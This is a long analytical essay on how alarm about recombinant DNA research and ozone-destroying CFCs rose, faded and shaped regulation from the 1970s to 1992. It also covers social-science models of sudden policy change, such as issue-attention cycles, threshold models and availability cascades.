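- Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. EK3 added feeding tests on animals.

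Neither physical nor biological containment was enough alone. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so even an EK2 strain could leave about 10,000 survivors after a one-litre spill. The NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for most of the research, but it had no such power over private companies.

### Cambridge and the attention loop

The scientists expected the Asilomar conference to calm people, but Time's 1977 cover story *Doomsday* reported that newspapers that had barely noticed the subject responded with scare headlines. Two months after the conference, Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings and objected that the participants had been making public policy in private.

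The attention loop is easiest to follow in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Scheffler (2025) traces the sequence in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. In February 1976 Harvard announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements without using the words "recombinant DNA", and few people came. Some Harvard biologists who opposed the laboratory later invited a city councillor to watch an internal review. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary noticed it and passed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking.

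Vellucci called a hearing for 23 June. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that residents packed City Hall and a high-school choir sang "This Land Is Your Land". Vellucci warned that "a Frankenstein" could crawl out of the laboratory, and Time repeated the remark to a national readership the next year. The council met again in July before another overflowing crowd and voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months. *Current Opinion*, from the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, specifies that the ban covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment.

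Coverage came before the mayor's statements and the statements then produced more coverage, as the attention loop requires. Cambridge residents were also receptive. Vellucci's voters in industrial East Cambridge had long resented decisions to put factories near their homes. Science for the People had warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

The council also created a review board. The city manager picked residents with no stake in the outcome, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. In an August 1976 letter to the council, the manager explained that a board of supporters and opponents of the research, with a few neutral citizens, would have set its members against one another. According to Cambridge Day, the residents met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. Scheffler adds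 that they required the scientists to show that the work was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt".

The board recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council's ordinance of February 1977 banned P4 work, required safety manuals and health monitoring, and set up a permanent city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined a unanimous vote for the ordinance. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, prominent Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the debate, both praised the board.

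This episode shows the full reassurance loop, in which concern led to visible action (a pause, an inquiry, a law) and the action removed most of the pressure for a ban. The action also had practical effects. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that Cambridge now forbade work that the NIH allowed.

### Why Congress passed nothing

Kennedy's first bill, for a commission to study new biomedical science, passed the Senate in May 1976 and died in the House. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, counted fourteen more bills between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978. None became law. The best known was Kennedy's 1977 bill. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, it would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with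 fines of up to $10,000 a day.

Early in 1977 a federal law looked likely, but some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm were changing their minds. In *Legislative the Laboratories*, Sullivan described an intensive campaign against the Kennedy bill by researchers who now believed the work could be done in complete safety. In a television interview that March, quoted in the history of science magazine Distillations, Berg said of the warning that at the time "it was the right thing to do", but could not say whether the decision would be the same a second time.

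The hardest dispute was over whether federal rules should override local ones. Universities wanted them to, as protection from other councils like Cambridge's, while environmental groups wanted towns and states to remain free to set stricter rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harvard withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the federal standard. Harley Staggers, a committee chairman, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement.

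In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo for the House health subcommittee, Zimmerman blamed the bills' failure on scientists' poor grasp of administrative law and a "deluge" of procedural amendments. The memo also noted that nobody in the negotiations had wanted safety standards other than the NIH guidelines, and the bills would mainly have extended those guidelines to private laboratories and made them enforceable. That agreement probably did more to sink the legislation than any single amendment. Most researchers were already following the guidelines, so letting a bill die did not leave the field without rules. The memo proposed a simpler two-year law, which Fredrickson endorsed, but it also failed.

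Maryland and New York passed state laws regulating recombinant DNA research, and several towns, including Princeton and Berkeley, passed local ones. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to say that no federal, state or local controls became law.

### What damped the alarm

The alarm faded for several reasons, and their timing helps to separate them.

Scientists' view of the risk changed first. A central fear at Asilomar had been that K-12 might turn into a dangerous germ or pass its new genes to one. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the first possibility was not a serious hazard. Some of the evidence predated their meeting. Fredrickson points out that a working group had made similar calculations for Asilomar, but the debate there moved too fast for people to absorb them.

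The NIH guidelines worked more slowly. Spivak and colleagues think the guidelines at first drew Congress in by signalling that the technique was no longer only theoretical. Visible action can feed both the attention loop and the reassurance loop, and here the attention came within weeks while the reassurance took a year or more.

Nobody fell ill, so the incident-response loop never started. The alarm may have subsided without any feedback, because a frightening story with no victims eventually stops being news. This explains well why national coverage faded, but not as well why Cambridge settled the matter in eight months, while the national argument was still at its height.

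The technique had commercial promise from early on. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976, as Yi (2025) notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In September 1978 Genentech announced that bacteria had made human insulin. But its hugely popular share offering came in October 1980, two years after the last of these bills had failed. Investors' enthusiasm for the offering therefore cannot have defeated the bills, although it may have hastened the later relaxation of the NIH guidelines. The NIH first relaxed them substantially at the end of 1978, and did so again in January 1980 and April 1982.

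### Self-regulation or a narrowed question

Many biologists remember all this as a success. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, an editorial for the fiftieth anniversary, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call Asilomar "a remarkable success story". They judge the fears raised there "greatly overstated", credit the guidelines with adapting as knowledge grew, and say that private companies complied voluntarily.

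Critics reply that the scientists kept control by defining the question. Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, argues that Asilomar treated the matter as a technical question for biomedical researchers, which suited leading researchers and, later, industry. Much uncertainty about the risks remained, so in Wright's view the facts alone cannot explain why the controls were removed. Britain gave trade unionists seats on its advisory group and followed a different policy from 1976 to 1978, then aligned its policy with that of the United States as worries about foreign competition grew. That fits Wright's argument, though both countries also had the reassuring evidence about K-12. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge board, made a related case in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). Yi lists Krimsky among those who fault Asilomar for leaving out moral and social questions.

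The record supports the critics on motive. Berg later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). The same reasoning appears in Egorov and Harstad's model, where a firm restrains itself to prevent a law, and in the voluntary commitments of AI companies. The Asilomar organisers circulated an open letter from Science for the People asking for public participation, but held no formal discussion of it. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, adds that the absence of Meselson, a campaigner against biological weapons, weakened the discussions on that subject.

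The critics' case is weaker on Cambridge, where outsiders took part but also set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as beyond their brief, and reached roughly the same answer as the scientists. The success story is complicated by the race to clone insulin, in which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines. The narrow question also left much unsettled, including who should profit and whether to release altered organisms on purpose, an issue that returned with genetically modified crops.

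Scheffler's anniversary study revises this account the most because it follows companies instead of universities. By 1980 the Cambridge committee had lost too many members to function, and a later ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. Biogen, which wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, brought them back. Its managers reasoned that "the battle" was over in Cambridge, while the neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. The company accepted inspections and fees but resisted a yearly permit review, which could have closed a plant after it had spent millions on it.

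When another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to open a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville in 1981, some 200 residents turned up to question it, and it gave up the site. It met similar resistance in Boston. Neither city had held an inquiry or passed rules in the 1970s, which suggests that Cambridge's inquiry and rules had helped reassure its residents. The comparison is imperfect, though. Residents of East Cambridge were still telling officials in 1980 that they were frightened, and a state cap on property taxes that year made every Massachusetts city keener on new business. Before a vote on the Genetics Institute's move to Cambridge in 1982, Vellucci privately told its chief executive, "I'm going to roast you", but added that there was no need to worry.

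In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically modified bacteria down a sink. In 1976 a plan for a laboratory had been enough to stop research in the city. This time the company's president had to sample sewer water and answer officials' questions. A year later Vellucci joked at the opening of Biogen's new plant.

Nationally, the change in how recombinant DNA was governed passes two of the three tests of a systemic shift. The NIH, a funding body, became a regulator without an accident prompting it. The change's persistence, the third test, is doubtful because most of the restrictions did not last, although the advisory committee did. Around Boston, the change passes all three tests. By 2024, ninety communities there had their own rules, many adopted with encouragement from an industry association founded in 1984. Lenders had come to require proof of local approval before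 financing a laboratory.

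## Ozone-destroying chemicals, 1974 to 1992: how an industry changed sides

Alarm about recombinant DNA faded after a few years and did not return, whereas alarm about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals, faded but came back in 1985. By the end of 1992, governments had agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 1996. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, had resisted the first controls but by then was urging regulators to speed up the last ones.

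General Motors' laboratories discovered CFCs in the 1920s as a refrigerant that, unlike earlier ones, did not poison people. Manufacturers later used them to propel hairspray and deodorant, blow bubbles into foam and clean electronic parts. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres above it. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

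Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

### The spray-can ban

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed this theory in *Nature* in 1974 and called for a ban on CFC spray cans. Pielke recounts in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress opened hearings that year and that a White House task force then recommended restrictions. The aerosol industry fought back hard, and one trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

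DuPont was more careful. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company helped pay for academic research into the theory and promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a serious threat. DuPont also asked for a delay of two or three years and warned that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans.

Companies and states acted before the federal government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would give up CFC propellants. Other brands followed, which put as much as 25 per cent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, New York required warning labels, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. By the time federal agencies banned nearly all CFC aerosols in 1978, many of the companies that filled the cans had little CFC business left to protect. The ban also cost little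 because it covered "nonessential" uses, for which manufacturers already had other propellants.

DuPont's loss was lasting. American producers now had too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. Most European governments did not follow the American example, so European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost about 20 per cent of the world market.

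### Why the issue went quiet

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to refrigeration and other uses, in response to a National Academy of Sciences report that predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 per cent. DuPont and other companies founded a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe think the companies hardly needed it, because the public and the press had lost interest once CFCs disappeared from aerosols.

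Public concern was therefore low while the official forecast was grim. The reassurance loop is a good explanation. Spray cans were the CFC product that people noticed and chose, and the ban let them feel that somebody had dealt with the problem. Part of the problem had in fact gone away, since world production stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983.

Interest had waned by 1980, and two later developments kept it low. Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, was unsympathetic to wider regulation, and in 1982 and 1983 the Academy lowered its estimate of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent.

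DuPont then stopped its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". *Du Pont*, a hostile case study from a campaign group, attributes the decision to Reagan's arrival and the end of political pressure. The two accounts are compatible, because a more expensive substitute can sell only if governments restrict the cheaper product. With no new rules expected, nobody developed substitutes, and the lack of substitutes made new rules look very costly. Meanwhile, growing use of CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam made up for the lost aerosol sales.

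### From Vienna to Copenhagen

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to do research and share data but required no cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. Its main practical value was as a framework for negotiating a later agreement, or protocol, that would require cuts.

Two months later three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third each southern spring. The models had predicted a slow, slight decline. They had left out chemical reactions that greatly speed up the destruction of ozone. These reactions happen on the particles of very cold clouds that form inside the ring of winds around Antarctica. In 1985 nobody was sure that they were the cause, and some scientists thought the hole was natural. But the phrase "ozone hole" gave newspapers an image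 to use, which a declining trend had not.

American regulators also faced pressure from the courts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on its own 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic production. The Reagan administration knew that US-only limits would put American companies at a disadvantage, so it had a reason to want a treaty.

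DuPont's position changed in 1986. In June, two of its scientists ran the growing production figures through standard models and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September, the company said it still saw no immediate hazard but concluded that "it now would be prudent to limit worldwide emissions". It backed an international protocol and estimated that, with the right incentives, substitutes could be on sale in volume within about five years. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

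In September 1987, negotiators in Montreal agreed to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. EPA officials had said that stopping the buildup would require an immediate cut of 85 per cent, which implies that the atmosphere was removing only about 15 units of CFCs for every 100 emitted. Halving emissions to 50 units would therefore reduce the yearly growth from 85 units to 35.

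The evidence grew stronger almost at once. Measurements from aircraft flying over Antarctica that autumn linked chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, to the missing ozone. In March 1988 an international review, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Less than a week later, DuPont promised to end all CFC production. *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, in the Los Angeles Times, noted that the company gave no timetable. By April, fifteen companies that used CFCs in foam food containers had agreed to switch away from them before the end of the year.

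Governments then tightened the treaty twice, in London in June 1990 and in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table shows the cuts in the main CFCs, from 1986 levels, that the treaty required of industrial countries.

| Agreement | Required cut | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | none | none |
| Montreal, 1987 | freeze, then 20%, then 50% | mid-1989, mid-1993, mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 20%, 50%, 85%, then 100% | 1993, 1995, 1997, 2000 |
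| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75%, then 100% | start of 1994, start of 1996 |

Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. The London meeting also set up a fund to help them pay for the change. In Copenhagen, governments added a timetable for phasing out HCFCs by 2030. These are weaker ozone destroyers that industry was using as substitutes.

This was a change in kind, which is one test of a systemic shift. In 1985 a few countries restricted one use of CFCs. By 1992 an international body controlled their production, and a large enough majority of its members could speed up the cuts without a new treaty. The change also meets the test of persistence, because the rules have outlasted the public alarm by decades. Proportion is harder to judge. The ozone hole was a large and real shock, so a large response needs less explaining than the abolition of the Atomic Energy Commission did.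 But the shock alone does not explain why the required cuts rose from half to a complete phase-out within three years.

### How each cut made the next one easier

Companies that expected regulation had reason to develop substitutes, which then made stricter rules cheap to comply with. The first half of this loop is well documented. Soon after the Montreal Protocol, The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described a race for replacements among corporate giants and small firms such as Petroferm, which was developing a new solvent. Patenting and scientific publishing on substitutes rose to more than double what they would probably have been without the treaty.

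The second half depended on how little CFC each product contained. The producers expected their substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as the two most common CFCs. If the refrigerant makes up half a per cent of a refrigerator's price, a tenfold increase in the refrigerant's cost adds only 4.5 per cent to that price. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or found ways of making them that needed no cleaning, and so never bought DuPont's replacement.

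Direct evidence shows that the substitutes influenced the rules in turn. In 1991 DuPont executives, by then heavily committed to the substitutes, encouraged the head of the EPA to bring forward the deadline for ending production of the older chemicals. In early 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop producing them by the end of 1995, and the Copenhagen meeting adopted nearly the same date for all industrial countries.

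Expert panels were a second mechanism. The protocol required its parties to review the controls regularly with expert advice, and from 1989 its technology panel recruited many of its members from the companies that made or used CFCs. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives these panels much of the credit for the later cuts. Engineers spent months comparing methods with counterparts at other firms, learned of solutions that no single company had, and took them back to their employers. The panel's first report found that the world could give up nearly all CFCs by 2000. Governments set tougher targets, which gave companies more reason to send good people to the next review.

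Industry experts could just as easily have used the panels to explain why nothing could be done. The pesticide methyl bromide came under the same treaty and the same kind of expert review, but American strawberry and tomato growers had no equally profitable replacement and obtained exemptions for years after the official phase-out. The panels seem to have sped up change where companies already had a reason to look for solutions.

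### A threshold for joining

Any country could hope to benefit from other countries' protection of the ozone layer while still selling cheap CFCs and goods that contained them. The Montreal Protocol countered this by limiting trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their CFC-filled refrigerators and air conditioners. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that such limits made each country's best decision depend on how many others had joined.

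Suppose there are 101 identical countries, each with 100 possible trading partners. Joining costs a country 20 a year more than it gains from its own cuts. Trade in the affected goods is worth 1 a year to a country for each partner, and it stops between members and non-members. If k of the other countries have joined, a new member bears the net cost of 20 and loses its trade with the 100 − k outsiders. A country that stays out loses its trade with the k members.

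| Others already in (k) | Cost of joining: 20 + (100 − k) | Cost of staying out: k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 30 | 90 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |

The threshold is 60. If fewer than 60 others have joined, each country does better outside, and existing members want to leave. Above 60, each country that joins raises the cost of staying out for the rest, until all have joined. Without trade limits, joining would cost 20 and staying out would cost nothing, however many had joined, so no country would join.

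If joining costs c instead of 20, the threshold is (100 + c)/2, so a fund or a cheaper substitute that halves the cost to 10 lowers the threshold from 60 to 55. The example also has hysteresis. Once every country has joined, a country gains by leaving only if c rises above 100, five times the cost that kept it out at the start.

Real countries differ, which helped the treaty get started. The EPA estimated that the benefits to the United States would be dozens of times the costs even if it acted alone, so the country did not need the threat of lost trade to join. The protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members did not have to cut off most of their trading partners.

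It is less clear how much the trade limits mattered to the countries that joined late. South Korea, a growing exporter of cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992, which fits the example. China and India held out for financial help and joined in 1991 and 1992, after the London meeting created the fund, so the money may have mattered more to them than the trade limits.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

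When companies ask for limits on their own business, as some AI executives did in 2026 by calling for slower development, people wonder about their motives. DuPont's executives always said their motive was science. One told Congress that nobody had mentioned money during the week of the 1988 decision. Heckert said the company had waited for hard evidence and then acted on it.

This is believable for 1988, when the pledge followed the Ozone Trends Panel's report within days and a DuPont scientist had sat on the panel. It is less believable for 1986, when DuPont said the remaining uncertainties were years or even decades from being resolved. The new information that year was mainly about the market. CFC production was growing again, and the models predicted serious damage only if that growth continued.

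The science may also have mattered through its effect on public opinion. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates left the Antarctic hole out of their talks because its cause was still in dispute. Maxwell and Briscoe nevertheless treat the discovery of the hole as the event that broke the political stalemate. The hole could well have preoccupied voters and ministers even though delegates kept it out of their scientific case.

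Fear of American rules fits the timing of the 1986 decision better. The EPA was talking about an 85 per cent cut, and DuPont's environmental manager and the head of the industry alliance both believed strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. DuPont had already lost ground to European rivals because of the aerosol ban. It supported the protocol only after American officials assured it that the terms would not favour the Europeans.

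The third explanation is profit. Commentators disagree about it because they disagree about whether substitutes existed. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont identified the leading replacement, HFC-134a, in 1976 and in 1980 patented a way to make it. In 1988 the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market". Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), which introduces an interview with Parson, argues that no economically viable alternatives existed when governments acted.

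Most of this dispute is about the word "existed". DuPont knew which molecules might work, but it had not finished testing whether they were poisonous, built factories to make them, or found customers willing to pay for them. It abandoned the research in the early 1980s, which it would hardly have done if it had a profitable replacement. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s, which contradicts a popular variant of the theory, that DuPont wanted CFCs banned because its patents were running out. Smith also rules out a change of management as the cause, because the managers involved stayed much the same.

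Profit explains why DuPont came to support regulation better than it explains when. CFCs earned little, and the substitutes would be specialised products that few competitors could make. But the substitutes were worth nothing without regulation, so DuPont had this incentive only when regulation looked likely. The threat of American rules probably caused its 1986 decision. The prospect of a better business made DuPont willing to accept a worldwide limit, and it moved from supporting a limit to supporting a phase-out because of the evidence that appeared in 1988. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that politics, science and economic incentives were all necessary.

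DuPont did not control the regulation that followed. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) counts DuPont and its British rival ICI among the firms that shaped governments' negotiating positions. But in 1990 Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and set limits on HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. By supporting the treaty, DuPont had also weakened the case against regulating its new products.

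### The ozone layer since

Chlorine leaves the stratosphere very slowly, so the benefits of the treaty arrive decades after the cuts. An international panel of scientists assesses the ozone layer every four years. In its last complete assessment, from 2022, the panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if policies stayed in place, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment has come out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report.

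The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year can make recovery look faster or slower than it is. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the smallest in decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributed its size to unusual winds and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. Its scientists estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their peak levels of 2000.

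One significant gap in the treaty is that it does not restrict ozone-destroying substances that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals. The negotiators exempted this use because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that the use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that the leaks are much larger. Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* reported that these leaks could delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by seven years.

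## How researchers explained sudden policy change, 1970s to 2010s

While Americans argued over nuclear reactors, gene splicing and aerosol sprays, social scientists began building general models of how an issue can stay dormant for years and then develop quickly. The models differ most in whether they predict that public pressure will fall or grow after a government acts.

### Downs and the bored public

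The economist Anthony Downs thought that Americans rarely keep their attention on one domestic problem for long, even when it remains unsolved. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. Before the problem is famous, conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public hardly notices.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that the government can fix things soon.
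3. People learn what a solution would cost, including sacrifices by those who benefit from the present arrangement.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue reaches its second stage.
5. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually live on.

Downs expected this cycle only for problems that most people do not suffer from, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are dull to watch on television.

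The history of CFCs broadly fits Downs's issue-attention cycle. But Americans seem to have lost interest because the ban on CFC spray cans reassured them, not because they had realized how much a solution would require, as Downs's account would suggest. Newspaper coverage would rise and fall in much the same way in either case.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency or other body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The peaks came at different times, usually at or soon after the height of public concern. In five areas where the data allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it.

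So government does not return to its earlier state when attention falls. This supports Downs's claim about the last stage and is a mild form of hysteresis. Much of the later activity was replacing agencies rather than founding them. In 1975 Congress replaced the Office of Economic Opportunity, Downs's own example of a survivor, and in 1981 it abolished the replacement.

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never made clear whether government acts before or after the public learns the cost. The order matters because if a law passes while the public is still enthusiastic, boredom comes too late to stop it. Downs also allowed each stage to last any length of time, so almost any rise and fall in attention can count as an example of the cycle.

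### Granovetter's crowd

Downs treated the public as one body whose members become alarmed together. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) started from differences in people's thresholds, or how many others must act before a person joins in.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter. Newspapers would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

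Luck can have the same effect. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 forming at random in a city whose residents' thresholds are spread evenly in this way. About 37 per cent of the crowds would contain no instigator, and another 14 per cent would stop at one rioter. Two protests in the same city could therefore end differently for reasons that studying the city would not reveal.

To find where any crowd stops, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share x has already joined, F(x) will have joined by the next round, so a crowd that starts from nothing grows until it reaches the lowest x at which F(x) = x. Suppose the thresholds follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 25 people and a standard deviation of σ. Then the condition for a crowd of 100 is

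100 Φ(z) = x, with z = (x − 25)/σ,

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its mean. Replacing x by 25 + σz and rearranging gives

σ = (25 − 100 Φ(z)) / (−z).

A crowd that stops below 25 people has a negative z. For negative z, the right-hand side has a maximum of about 12.22, at z = −1.55, when the crowd has six people. If σ is larger than this maximum, the equation has no solution below 25, and the crowd keeps growing until nearly everyone has joined.

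| Standard deviation of thresholds | Where a crowd starting from zero stops | Size beyond which it would grow to the maximum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 14.4 | 100 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 100 |
| 12.2 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 100 |
| 12.5 | 100 | any size | 100 |

Average willingness to riot is the same in all four rows. There are slightly more very willing and very unwilling people at 12.5 than at 12.2, but nobody watching the square would notice the difference. Even at 12.5, the crowd grows slowly at first. About ten people have joined after thirteen rounds, and practically everyone has joined after nineteen.

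Reversing the change may not reverse the outcome. Suppose that people also go home when too few others remain. Once all 100 are in the square, cutting the standard deviation of their thresholds from 12.5 back to 12 sends nobody home, because everyone still sees more than enough people to stay. The crowd remains at 100, although it would have stopped growing at four if the standard deviation had been 12 from the start. With the standard deviation at 12, lowering the average threshold from 25 to 24.6 is enough to fill the square, but the average must then rise above 75 to empty it.

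The economist Thomas Schelling was working on similar models at about the same time. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same set of preferences can support several stable outcomes. The trade limits in the Montreal Protocol relied on this, except that diplomats could lower countries' thresholds by rewriting the treaty. Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from a group's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed across its members.

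Researchers cannot observe a person's threshold until that person acts. One early test, a 1977 dissertation by David Dozier, used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from the women's characteristics in 18 villages and used those estimates to predict adoption in the other five. The predictions were more accurate than those of ordinary statistical methods only when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and nobody could have measured some of those characteristics beforehand.

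People may also do the same thing at the same time without influencing one another. Granovetter quotes Max Weber's example of pedestrians who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Several governments that regulate a technology in the same year may be copying each other or responding to the same accident report.

### Hidden opinions

Thresholds are even harder to estimate when people conceal what they want. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977 a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability, but the Shah fled sixteen months later. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa ran out.

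People in the model weigh what others will think of them against the discomfort of hiding their real views. In one example, nobody publicly supports the opposition, and because everyone expects that to continue, nobody speaks out. If people came to believe that more than 20 per cent supported it, its public support would climb to 100 per cent. In a second example, they would have to believe that more than 50 per cent supported it, and its public support would then climb only to 80 per cent. Kuran measures "revolutionary potential" by subtracting the expected support needed to start the climb from the support eventually reached. It is 0.8 in the first society and 0.3 in the second, although both governments appear to have unanimous support.

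Discontent alone does not start the process. In a further case, a fifth of the population wholeheartedly prefers the opposition and still keeps quiet.

In democracies, voters can reject a government by secret ballot, so concealed opinions probably matter more inside agencies, companies and parties. The Atomic Energy Commission looked united about emergency cooling until the 1972 hearings exposed the doubts of its own staff. The theory is weak because it can explain almost any surprise afterwards. Unless somebody measured private opinion beforehand, perhaps with anonymous surveys, researchers cannot tell whether people had been hiding a preference or formed it during the upheaval.

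Kuran later worked with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on public fears about health and safety. People tend to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argued in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that this habit can reinforce itself. Some people adopt a belief because others seem better informed (an informational cascade). Others repeat it to avoid disapproval (a reputational cascade). Both groups keep the danger in conversation and in the news, which makes it easier to recall and so more believable. Campaigners who understand this process can try to start it deliberately.

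Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a waterway that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a resident, saw frightening articles in the local paper and went door to door organising protests. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, President Carter declared another, and the governor, who was facing an election, agreed to relocate 239 families. Some officials soon toned down their warnings, but the fear kept growing. In 1980 a leaked study reported damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Scientists later discredited it, but by then it had been on the front page of the *New York Times*, and Carter had ordered the relocation of 700 more families.

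That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

Events happened in the order the attention loop requires. Kuran and Sunstein add that the Environmental Protection Agency had started drafting a waste law before the publicity began, so the cascade sped up a law that officials already wanted. They also write that nobody had proved the site ever endangered anyone. That now looks too confident, because Austin and colleagues, in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (2011), found that children born there before the evacuation were premature more often than expected.

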